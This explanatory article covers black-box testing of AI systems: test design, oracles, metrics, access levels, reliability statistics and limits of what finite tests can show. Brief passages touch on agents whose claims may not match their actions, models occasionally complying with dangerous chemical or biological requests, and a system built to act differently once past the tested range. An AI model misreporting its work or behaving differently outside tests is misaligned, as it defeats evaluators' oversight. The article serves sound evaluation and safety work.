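# Input-output black-box testing of AI systems: stimulus scenarios, reference comparisons and what the results can establish

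## How an input-output test of an AI system is built

In an input-output test, or black-box test, of an AI system, an evaluator presents inputs chosen in advance, records the outputs and compares them with a standard of correct behaviour. The evaluator does not use the system's code, its weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts) or its internal states. Software engineers have long tested ordinary programs in this way. The method also applies to AI products as different as speech recognisers, chatbots, weeding robots and driverless shuttles, since each turns an input into observable behaviour.

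One of the fuller accounts of the method comes from the Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE), the French national laboratory for measurement and testing, where Guillaume Avrin headed the AI evaluation department. *Artificial intelligence evaluation* (Avrin, 2023) presents the input-output test as the general principle of LNE's work on AI, which began in 2008. In an earlier chapter for the OECD, in *Assessing artificial intelligence capabilities*, Avrin reported more than 950 evaluations since that year, in language processing, image processing and robotics. LNE now gives a figure above 1,500.

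In an interview with the magazine ActuIA, Avrin used "black box" for any system whose inner workings are inaccessible physically, logically or simply to human understanding. By that definition, a neural network remains a black box even when its owner discloses every weight, because nobody can work out the decision rule from the weights. Evaluators must then rely on experiment. Avrin compared this with the hardness of a material, which LNE measures by experiment when it cannot calculate it from the chemical composition.

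### From task to verdict

Messina, Avrin and Ribeiro, drawing on experience at LNE and NIST (the American standards institute), divide an evaluation into three operations: define a task, give the system a defined set of inputs, and measure the quality of its outputs, usually against a reference set. Each operation involves decisions that are easy to overlook but affect the results.

The first step is to define the task. In LNE's campaigns, the body that pays for the campaign does this, rather than the evaluator, by saying what it needs a system to do. The laboratory then checks whether it can make the criteria objective, collect test data and pass them to the participants, and whether the competing systems are similar enough to compare. An evaluation plan sets out the tasks, the characteristics to measure, the metrics, the test data or environments, and the software tools.

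Next the evaluator needs stimulus scenarios, each of which is the input, or the sequence of inputs and conditions, that the system meets in one test. For a speech recogniser, a scenario may be a single audio clip. For a vehicle, it may be a street with a parked van, heavy rain and a pedestrian who steps out at a set moment. The scenarios should come from the operating domain, the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work. *Tests and Audit Requirements*, a report by Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues from the French PRISSMA project on automated mobility, describes such a domain for an automated shuttle: urban roads, some of them narrow, free-flowing and congested traffic, day and night, and light and intense rain. For one trial, the report includes car following and obstacle avoidance in the domain but excludes roundabouts and U-turns on the grounds that the test track had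 none. A domain can therefore be narrowed to fit the test facilities, and success in this trial would not show whether the shuttle can handle roundabouts or U-turns.

Developers must not see the scenarios beforehand, because a system that learns could fit itself to them, and developers could tune the design of one that does not. LNE publishes the test environment with the results so that others can reproduce the experiment. It also tries to test competing systems at about the same time, because outdoor conditions never repeat exactly and it would be unfair to test one robot in heavy rain and another in sunshine.

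The evaluator records the system's output in each scenario, such as a transcript, a label or a robot's path. Avrin calls this output the "hypothesis", though it is not a scientific conjecture. For AI agents, which are programs that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, recording only the final answer may not be enough. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), guidance from Singapore's AI safety institute (Singapore AISI), recommends that evaluators also score how an agent reached its result and check whether what it claims to have done matches what it did.

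The hypothesis is compared with a reference. LNE takes its references from human experts who annotate the test data, or from measuring instruments in the test facility. Evaluators call such a reference the ground truth, meaning that they treat it as correct, though it can contain errors. LNE has several people annotate each item and calculates how far they agree with one another and how consistent each person is. Many tasks have no single right answer. For these, Singapore AISI accepts a list of criteria as the reference, for example that an email must contain no personal addresses or that an agent must have called the email tool.

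A test oracle is any procedure that decides whether an output is correct, such as comparison with an annotated answer, a fixed rule or a human judge. ISO/IEC (2020), a technical report on testing AI-based systems, treats the oracle problem as the main challenge in the field. The problem is that testers find it hard to determine the expected result, and so cannot tell whether a test has passed.

A metric is the formula that turns the comparison into a score. Some metrics need no reference, such as the time a robot takes to finish a course. Most of them express a distance between reference and hypothesis, and word error rate, one of LNE's metrics for speech transcription, shows how this works. Suppose that a person speaks a command of ten words and a recogniser transcribes it. A scoring program lines up the two word sequences so as to need the fewest corrections:

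| | | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | please | turn | off | the | kitchen | lights | before | you | go | out | – |
| Hypothesis | please | turn | on | the | kitchen | lights | before | – | go | out | now |

The recogniser has put one word in place of another ("on" for "off"), left one out ("you") and added one ("now"). With S substitutions, D deletions, I insertions and N words in the reference,

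WER = (S + D + I) / N = (1 + 1 + 1) / 10 = 30%.

The divisor is the length of the reference, so a transcript with many added words can have an error rate above 100%. For a whole test set, evaluators normally divide the total errors by the total reference words. If a second command has two words and the recogniser gets one wrong, the combined rate is 4/12, or 33%, while the average of the two commands' rates is 40%.

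Another transcript of the first command, "uh please turn off the kitchen light before you go out now", has two insertions and one substitution, so it also scores 30%. This transcript would turn the lamp off, whereas the one in the table would leave it on. Word error rate gives every word the same weight, which is reasonable for evaluating a typist's work but rather poor for evaluating voice control of a light. A metric that counted correctly executed commands would distinguish the two recognisers.

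Deciding whether a system passes requires comparing its score with a threshold. Singapore AISI notes that no universal threshold exists and offers two ways to set one. An evaluator can list failures that are unacceptable however good the other results are, and require the developer to fix them and retest. Or the evaluator can compare the system with its own earlier version, with human performance or with similar products. For the light switch, a buyer might accept an average word error rate of 10% but still reject any recogniser that ever mistakes "off" for "on". It is safest to settle these criteria before the official results come in. LNE does this with a dry run, trying several metrics and test environments before finalising the protocol.

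### Functions, tasks and complete systems

Testers can apply the same procedure to part of a system or to the whole system. Avrin separates functionality benchmarks from task benchmarks. A functionality is a capability too low-level to be useful alone, such as a robot's ability to work out where it is. A task achieves something useful in itself, such as finding and fetching an object, which requires a robot to locate itself, map the room, avoid obstacles, recognise the object and grasp it. LNE's evaluation of weeding robots had separate tests for the recognition of crops and weeds, the mechanical or electrical weeding action, and the complete robot.

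Neither kind of test can replace the other. A task test shows whether the robot fetched the object, but if it failed, the score does not show which component was responsible. Function tests can locate the weakness, but good components do not guarantee a good robot, because much depends on how they are put together. Messina and colleagues explain that errors propagate in a pipeline, where each module passes its output to the next, and that the whole cannot perform better than its weakest part. Many recent systems have no such modules to test, because developers train one model end to end, from raw input to final output. Avrin notes that nobody can measure how well an end-to-end dialogue system recognises the names of people and places, since no component produces that result.

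For language models, the corresponding distinction is between the model and the complete system, which includes whatever the developer has built around the model, such as a searchable document store, input and output filters, tools and memory. A benchmark score for the model alone does not measure the complete system. Singapore AISI gives the example of fabricated content. A general-purpose model may invent a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot may invent a refund policy. A strong model can still fail once a company connects it to its own data and tools, so the institute advises evaluators to access the system the same way its users do, with the filters and tools in place.

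### Tests, audits and levels of access

The two general approaches to assessment are testing and auditing. In an audit, as Avrin describes it, the assessor analyses verifiable evidence such as records and statements of fact. An auditor of a speech recogniser might read the developer's procedure for checking its training data, whereas a tester plays recordings to the recogniser. Régnier and colleagues likewise list audits separately from simulation, controlled-environment tests and open-road tests as ways to verify automated vehicles. Writers on AI governance use "audit" more broadly. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define an audit as any structured evaluation meant to identify risks and improve transparency, and report that most of the recent audits of leading AI systems were black-box tests.

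Casper and colleagues also define the levels of access that an evaluator may have:

- Black-box access lets the evaluator design inputs, send them to the system and analyse the outputs.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, such as the probabilities from which a language model draws its next word, or some of its activations (the numbers that pass through the network while it works).
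- White-box access opens the full system: weights, activations, gradients (which show how a small change in a weight or an input would alter the output) and the freedom to fine-tune, that is, to train the model further.
- "Outside-the-box" access concerns the system's history and surroundings: training data, source code, documentation, details of deployment, the developer's own test results.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that the first three levels are cumulative and the fourth is separate. For example, an evaluator could have all the training records without having any of the weights.

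Papers define grey-box access, the middle of this scale, differently. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a grey-box investigator has logs, prompts and records of tool calls but no model internals, as a firm that deploys another company's model usually does. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) classes fine-tuning as grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues class it as white-box. It also says that black-box evaluators sometimes see the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer. Readers of a "grey-box evaluation" therefore need to check what access the evaluators had.

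Someone with access to all of a model's weights can still run a black-box test, and often will, because it is quick. Outside evaluators tend to have less choice. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, developers decide how much access to give them and often let them only send queries. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends query access as the minimum an auditor needs, since it yields concrete evidence about the particular system and lets the auditor repeat a query as often as necessary. Whether it is enough for a safety audit is disputed.

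### Datasets, simulators and physical testbeds

An evaluator can present scenarios in three kinds of environment. A dataset is a fixed collection of recorded inputs. A simulator generates a virtual environment that responds to what the system does. A physical testbed is a real place, such as a test track or a field sown with weeds. Avrin ranks the three on seven criteria, five of which appear here:

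| Criterion | Physical testbed | Simulator | Dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism of scenarios | best | worst | middle |
| Reproducibility and repeatability | worst | best | best |
| Exhaustiveness of scenarios | worst | best | middle |
| Dynamic, closed-loop testing | best | middle | worst |
| Low cost per test | worst | best | middle |

The ranks are based on the laboratory's experience and give only an order, so they do not measure how much realism a simulator loses. They also suit robots better than software. A translation program normally takes text as input, so a dataset of real documents may be as realistic as any other environment.

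In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what it encounters next. Recorded street video cannot provide this because it continues unchanged when the vehicle brakes. A simulator can, and it can also stage near-accidents that would be too dangerous to stage with people in the road. LNE's simulation platform can run through several million variations of an environment. But when the robot is also simulated, the test covers only the algorithm and omits factors such as the time the real machine takes to process its data. As a compromise, LNE places the real robot in front of a 300-degree screen and uses motion capture to make a digital twin repeat its movements in the simulation. The laboratory has a third platform for testing the robot's physical abilities, with rough terrain, door handles, valves and a climatic chamber.

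Exhaustiveness matters because an AI system's score at the tested points may not carry over to the points between them. Avrin remarked to ActuIA that a person passes a driving test in thirty minutes, while an autonomous vehicle has to cover several thousand kilometres before approval. Evaluators measure exhaustiveness as coverage, the share of the operating domain that the tested scenarios represent, which depends on how they divide the domain. If an evaluator distinguishes three kinds of weather, two of light, four speeds and five pedestrian positions, there are 120 combinations, and 60 tests of different combinations cover half of them. If the evaluator splits the speeds into eight steps instead, there are 240 combinations, and the same 60 tests of the same vehicle cover a quarter. A coverage figure therefore means little unless the evaluator states which factors varied and in what steps.

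### Reliability and the average score

Most people who commission a test want to know whether they can depend on the system. Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system performs as required, under stated conditions, for a stated time or number of uses. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that a claim of reliability is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a specified operating envelope (their term for the operating domain, in which they include the intended users and expected inputs) and documented evidence. In their view, average accuracy on a benchmark measures only capability.

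An average failure rate doesn't account for how often each kind of input occurs in real use, which engineers call the operational profile. For example, a speech recogniser that fails on 2% of 500 test commands recorded in a quiet room and 20% of 500 recorded in a moving car has an average failure rate of 11%. A user who gives nine in ten commands in a quiet home and the rest in the car should expect a failure rate of 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%, while a user with the opposite pattern should expect 18.2%.

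Reliability also depends on the stated number of uses. If each user gives ten commands a day and failures are independent, the chance of a day without a failure is 0.962¹⁰, or about 68%, for the first user and 0.818¹⁰, or about 13%, for the second. Engineers count only figures like these, tied to a profile and a period, as statements of reliability. The figures still assume that the failure rates from the test hold in the kitchen and the car.

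An average also may not show whether a system fails on the same inputs each time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this by running every task several times. If an agent succeeds in a proportion p of the runs of a task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², which is 1 when it always succeeds or always fails and 0 when it succeeds half the time. Suppose two agents attempt ten tasks five times each, and both succeed in 30 of the 50 runs, a mean success rate of 60%. The first agent completes the same six tasks every time and never completes the other four. Its consistency is 1, and a user can learn which tasks to give it. The second succeeds in three runs out of five on every task. Its consistency is 0.04, and a user can't safely leave any of the tasks to it.

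Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task of two benchmarks, one for general assistance and one for customer service, and found low outcome consistency in all of them. Two benchmarks are a narrow sample of what agents do, but the result shows that the difference between the two imaginary agents matters in practice. They also measured robustness (whether performance holds up when someone rephrases the instruction or a tool fails), predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success) and safety (how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm follows). They left safety out of the overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage the other 1% would still have a good average.

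A count of failures needs a measure of exposure, such as miles, hours of work or tool calls. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with 479 occasions when four companies' test vehicles left autonomous mode on Californian roads. Ranking the companies by raw count gives a different order from ranking them by events per mile. The evidence also comes from one configuration of the system. Pan and colleagues want developers who change a prompt, model or tool to document the change and test the affected parts again, since the old results may no longer apply.

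## Theory: what passing a finite number of tests says about the failure rate

A test campaign has a limited number of scenarios, often a few hundred, whereas a system in use may receive millions of inputs. Statisticians relate test results to performance in use through the failure probability p, the chance that the system fails on an input drawn at random from the operational profile. If p is the same for every test and the tests are independent, the system passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

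### Tests without a failure

Suppose a speech recogniser carries out 300 test commands without a mistake. A flawed recogniser might do this by luck. One with a failure rate of 5% would pass all 300 about twice in ten million attempts, so the testers can dismiss that rate. One with a failure rate of 1% would pass 4.9% of the time, and one with a failure rate of 0.2% would pass 55% of the time.

By convention, testers who work at 95% confidence reject every failure rate that would give a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't reject solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small,

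p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if a system passes all n tests, testers can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. That bound is about 1% after 300 passes and 0.1% after 3,000. A single failure raises it to about 4.7/n, so one mistake in 300 commands supports only the claim that the rate is below about 1.6%.

The 95% describes the method. If testers applied it to many recognisers with a failure rate of just over 1%, about one in twenty would pass all 300 tests, and the testers would wrongly claim that its failure rate was below 1%. This does not mean that this particular recogniser has a 95% chance of having a failure rate below 1%, because that chance also depends on what the testers knew beforehand.

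Under this rule, a system needs a true failure rate well below the claimed one to have a good chance of passing. A recogniser with a true failure rate of 0.1% has only a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. For an 80% chance, its true rate has to be about 0.0074%, roughly a thirteenth of the claimed rate. Even a 0.1% failure rate is not very strict for somebody who gives ten commands a day, because the recogniser would have a 97% chance of failing at least once in a year, or 3,650 commands.

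### The margin of error of a score

Few AI systems get everything right, so evaluators more often report a score with some failures in it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary population of similar questions. The score on the sample is then an estimate of the score on the population, and its standard error measures how far such an estimate typically strays. For n questions with right-or-wrong answers it is

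SE = √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p can be the proportion of wrong answers or of right ones, since the result is the same. A model that answers 90% of 500 questions correctly has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/500), or 1.34 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 87.4% to 92.6%. For a perfect score the formula gives a standard error of zero, which is absurd, and the rule of three is the better guide.

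The calculation treats each question as independent. But many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. Suppose the 500 questions consist of 100 passages with five questions each. If the model always gets all five questions about a passage right or all five wrong, the evaluators effectively have 100 observations. The standard error is then √(0.9 × 0.1/100), or 3 points, and the interval runs from 84.1% to 95.9%.

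Real benchmarks usually fall between this extreme and full independence. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which social scientists developed for surveys of related people. For every pair of questions in the same group, he multiplies the two scores' distances from the average. The product is positive when both scores lie on the same side of the average, so groups that succeed or fail together increase the total. Adding these products, divided by n², to the square of the ordinary standard error gives the square of the clustered one. Miller calculated both for Anthropic models on three benchmarks:

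| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Ratio | Equivalent number of independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,000 |
| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 700 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

The last column shows the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio. By this measure, RACE-H provides more evidence than DROP, although it has barely a third as many questions.

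Scores also vary by chance because most language models choose their words partly at random. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, warns that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Evaluators can reduce this noise by asking each question several times and averaging the results. In an example from Miller, where the chance of a right answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, asking twice cuts the variance by a third and asking four times cuts it by half. More repeats can't cut it by more than two thirds in this example, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. An evaluator who asks 500 questions ten times each but enters them in the formula as 5,000 questions will get an interval that is too narrow.

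Comparing two models takes less data if both answer the same questions. Suppose a second model scores 87% on the 500 questions. If the evaluators know only the two scores, the standard error of the 3-point difference is 2.0 points, and the 95% interval includes zero. If they compare the models question by question and the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to 1.4 points and the interval runs from 0.2 to 5.8 points. The standard error falls because many of the same questions are hard for both models, and pairing the answers removes this shared variation from the comparison.

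### What breaks when the assumptions fail

These calculations require the scenarios to be independent and follow the operational profile, the system to stay the same, and the oracle to judge correctly. Testers rarely meet all of these conditions.

A test record with no failures is weaker evidence when the scenarios are related, just as a score is. A tester who films 300 street scenes and makes ten versions of each by changing the colour of the parked cars has 3,000 tests. If the colour never affects the vehicle's behaviour, all ten versions of a scene pass or fail together, and 3,000 passes support an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate rather than 0.1%.

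A mismatch between the tests and the operational profile can do far more damage. If the testers recorded all 3,000 commands in a quiet room, they can claim a failure rate below 0.1% there. A user who gives one command in ten in a moving car could face an overall failure rate of 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 100%, or about 10%, because the tests don't rule out a 100% failure rate in the car. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, observe that the reliability of an operating system differs greatly between sites, and that engineers had no way to convert results from one environment to another. Testers who sampled every condition separately can reweight the results for a given user, but they can't do this for conditions they left out, where the failures may be concentrated.

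If the recogniser fails on command 2,000 and the developer corrects the fault, testers can't keep counting from the 1,999 earlier passes, because the corrected program is a new program. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad repair can make it less reliable by any amount. In their view, the only way to gain confidence in the repair is to run the new version for a long time without a failure that stems from the repair. The failure rate can also change while the program stays the same. A chatbot may be more likely to break a rule in the hundredth turn of a conversation than in the first, so testers would need enough conversations to estimate the rate at each length.

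If the oracle detects only half of the failures, the chance of a clean record becomes (1 − p/2)ⁿ. This doubles the bound, so 300 passes support a claim that the failure rate is below 2%. If the oracle always accepts a certain kind of wrong output, perhaps because the answer key contains the same mistake, no number of passes puts a bound on how often that kind occurs. An oracle can also mark correct outputs as failures. When the key is wrong for 2% of the questions, a perfect system scores 98%, and evaluators can't measure failure rates much below 2% unless they check the apparent failures by hand.

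### Failure rates of one in a billion

Some systems must fail far less often than any of these examples. Engineers most often quote the requirement for civil airliners, which is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour of operation. The official figure excludes software faults, but Littlewood and Strigini consider it unreasonable to exempt software where engineers quantify every other risk. They also defend the figure on the grounds that, in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, a critical system that just meets it still has a probability of about 0.1 of failing at least once, and an aircraft has many such systems.

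The rule of three applies to hours of testing as well as to numbers of tests. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour, testers need about three billion hours (3/10⁻⁹), or some 340,000 years, without a failure.

Butler and Finelli, at NASA's Langley Research Center, reached similar figures in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. For a requirement ten times stricter, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, they calculated the average time until one failure. It is 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, when testing one system, and 114 years when testing 10,000 at once. Fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

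Faster testing helps only when a program rarely receives inputs in use. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a program that receives one input a day needs about 1.3 years of testing for the same requirement, and one that receives an input a month needs 16 days. A flight-control program receives ten or more inputs a second, so it still needs 1.14 million years. Butler and Finelli add that testers must also decide whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing the output.

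Reliability growth models try to get more from limited testing by extrapolating from the debugging record. They fit a curve to the failure rate as programmers remove faults, and predict the rate after the next repair. Butler and Finelli applied this method to a program whose failure probability per input was 0.98 after the first repair and 0.00077 after the sixth. If the fitted trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the requirement, and finding the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years. Progress slows, Littlewood and Strigini explain, because faults that cause frequent failures appear early. The remaining faults rarely cause failures, so each repair lowers the failure rate less. In one command-and-control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than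 fourfold.

Another idea is redundancy, where three teams write separate versions of a program and the system takes a majority vote. The system then fails only when at least two versions fail on the same input. If each version fails once in a million inputs and the failures are independent, this happens on about three inputs in 10¹². Testers could then measure the one-in-a-million rate for each version and calculate the system's rate from it.

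The assumption that different versions of a program fail independently is weak. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, the others become more likely to fail on it too. Testing also cannot confirm independence at the required level. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour but fail together at 10⁻⁷, a thousand times more often than independence would predict. A hundred years of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure. Multiplying the error rate of an AI model by that of a second model that checks it relies on the same assumption.

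Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers must either accept a more modest reliability requirement or give up on proving it by experiment. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but also acknowledges how difficult it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way. Testing can still support less demanding claims. Showing that a failure rate is below 10⁻⁴ per hour takes 30,000 hours of testing without a failure, which 100 copies of a system can complete in under two weeks.

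### How many miles a driverless car must drive

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applies the same mathematics to cars. In 2013 American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. An autonomous fleet would have to drive 275 million miles, or 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), without a death to show at 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

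That is the minimum, since it allows for no deaths at all. To estimate the rate to within 20%, the testers need (1.96/0.2)², or 96, deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles. Less severe events are more frequent and need much less driving:

| What the test must show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
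| Rate no higher than the human one, with no events in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Testers who drive the distances in the last row have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If the cars were only 5% safer than people, the distance needed for deaths would rise to 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock consider even these distances optimistic because the calculations treat the human rate as fixed and known. The death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 and has changed since, and many injuries and crashes go unreported.

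The obstacle is mainly the size of a test fleet. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, calculates that 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in six weeks, but with that many on the road, the cars are already in wide use and the test comes too late to decide on their release. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had almost reached that distance by the end of June 2026, with 271.3 million miles driven without a driver, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*.

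The demonstration is still incomplete. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* mentions a death in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell and was hit by another car. The human benchmark counts deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison should probably include this one. With one death, the minimum distance required rises to about 435 million miles. Clubic also notes that Waymo's mileage comes only from city streets, while the benchmark covers all American roads, and that Waymo still has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. The distance driven is more than enough to analyse injuries.

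### Adding evidence from before the test

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian statistics lets them combine that knowledge with the test results to calculate the probability that the failure rate is below a given bound. People often mistake a confidence level for this probability. The method starts from a prior, a distribution that expresses how plausible each failure rate is before the test.

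Littlewood and Strigini work this out for a system with a constant failure rate λ per hour. They choose a prior with two parameters, a and b, in which the plausibility of λ is proportional to λᵃ⁻¹e⁻ᵇλ. A system with rate λ survives t₀ hours of testing with probability e⁻λt₀. Multiplying the two gives a distribution of the same form with b + t₀ in place of b, so b works like hours of failure-free experience from before the test. The probability that the system survives another t hours is then

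((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))ᵃ.

For an observer with no prior knowledge, a = 1 and b = 0, and the formula becomes t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another 1,000 is one half. Even odds of surviving 10⁹ hours therefore require 10⁹ hours of observation without a failure. With this prior, there is a 95% probability that λ lies below 3/t₀, the same bound as the rule of three gave before.

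A strong prior raises the result, but the result then depends mostly on the prior. Suppose an engineer wants to conclude that a system has even odds of surviving a million hours, and can test it for only 1,000. With a = 1, b must be 999,000. The engineer must therefore believe before the test that the system has even odds of surviving 999,000 hours, and the test raises that figure by 1,000 hours.

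Such a belief needs evidence of its own. A company's record with earlier products is one source, but it is usually short. If a development method has produced ten ultra-reliable systems in ten attempts and the engineer started from ignorance, the probability of success on the next attempt is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the new system falls short. This calculation assumes that the new product is of the same kind as the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted measure of how similar two programs are. They also considered mathematical proofs, which can establish that a design has a certain property. But a proof may contain an error, and the description it applies to may not match the real environment. They judged that combining several sources improves confidence, but not dramatically. For AI, anyone basing a prior on an earlier version of a model would likewise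 have to justify treating the two versions as similar.

### From a small sample to rare outputs

The methods so far record only whether each output was acceptable. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead uses each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. A language model may, for example, refuse a dangerous request 99 times and comply the hundredth time. In a small test, even the worst query may have a probability too low to produce a visible failure. But testers can use the highest probabilities in the sample to estimate how much higher they will go in a larger one.

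To extrapolate, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. They assume that the highest scores follow a Gumbel distribution, one of the three forms that extreme values tend towards. The logarithm of the share of queries above a given score then falls in a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

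In practice, −ln p for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in a hundred typically has p = e⁻¹⁶, or about one in nine million, and the worst in a thousand has p = e⁻⁸, or about one in 3,000. If the exponent keeps halving, the worst query in 10,000 has p = e⁻⁴, or 1.8%, and the worst in 100,000 has p = e⁻², or 13.5%. A test with 1,000 queries and one answer to each would almost certainly have shown no failure.

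Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each substance, made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000, and compared them with the worst query in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time across all settings, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The method underestimated the probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to the whole sample. This difference is important because an underestimate gives false reassurance.

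The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of the same forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the others must have been off by at least 3.5 orders on average. A forecast from ten data points depends heavily on which queries happen to be in the sample. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the things still to add.

The main experiments also went beyond black-box access. To save computation, they used the model's word probabilities to calculate the probability of one particular harmful sentence. An evaluator who sees only outputs has to repeat each query many times. In a smaller trial that did this, with at least 100 answers to each query, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether at least one query would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

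Like the rule of three, the method needs test queries from the same distribution as the queries the system receives in use. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adapt their queries to the model, which would break this condition. They tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion spans six. They expect the trend to hold that far, but checking it would require running the billion queries that the forecast is meant to make unnecessary. The sample might also not reach the part of the distribution where the straight line begins.

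## Theory: different systems that give the same test results

Sampling theory helps only if the tests resemble real use. When they don't, two systems can give identical outputs in every test and still behave differently afterwards, and no analysis of the test results can distinguish them. The theory of this problem dates from the 1950s, and three papers from 2026 apply it to AI.

### Machines known only by their inputs and outputs

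In 1956 Edward Moore published *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines*, a set of thought experiments about machines with finitely many internal states. Each input moves such a machine to a new state, and the tester sees only the outputs. Two states are distinguishable if some sequence of inputs gives different outputs when the machine starts in one state rather than the other. Moore proved that in some machines every pair of states is distinguishable, yet no experiment can determine which state the machine started in.

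A box with a lamp and two buttons shows how this can happen:

| State | Lamp | State after the red button | State after the blue button |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | off | D | C |
| B | off | A | C |
| C | off | D | D |
| D | on | B | B |

Suppose the tester has this table and finds the lamp off, so the box is in A, B or C. The red button distinguishes A from B, because it turns the lamp on from A but not from B. But it takes the box to D from both A and C, so no later press can show which of those two it started in. The blue button distinguishes A from C, because it turns the lamp on from C but not from A. But it takes the box to C from both A and B, so no later press can distinguish those two. If the box started in A, the tester therefore can't confirm this, whichever button they press first. *Inexhaustible uncertainty*, a text on the University of Auckland's website, compares this result to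 Heisenberg's uncertainty principle.

A tester with two identical boxes could learn the starting state by pressing red on one and blue on the other. Someone who tests a chatbot can usually get a second copy by opening a new conversation. This doesn't work if the chatbot keeps a memory between conversations, or if it is an agent that has just deleted a file.

Extra copies don't help much when the tester has no table. For any machine and any finite series of tests, an engineer can design a second machine that gives the same outputs in those tests and different ones later. The second machine needs only an internal counter that changes its behaviour after, say, 1,000 inputs. A tester who never enters more than 1,000 inputs in a row can't detect the difference. If the tester knows the maximum number of states, there is a known limit to how high the counter can go, and a long enough series of tests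 can detect the difference.

### Whether tests can show that a program has no errors

In *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, Zhu, Hall and May quote Edsger Dijkstra's 1972 claim that testing can show the presence of bugs, "but never their absence". The claim does not hold for a program with few possible inputs and no memory, because a tester can run it on every input, but it holds in practice for most programs. A program that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take 585 years.

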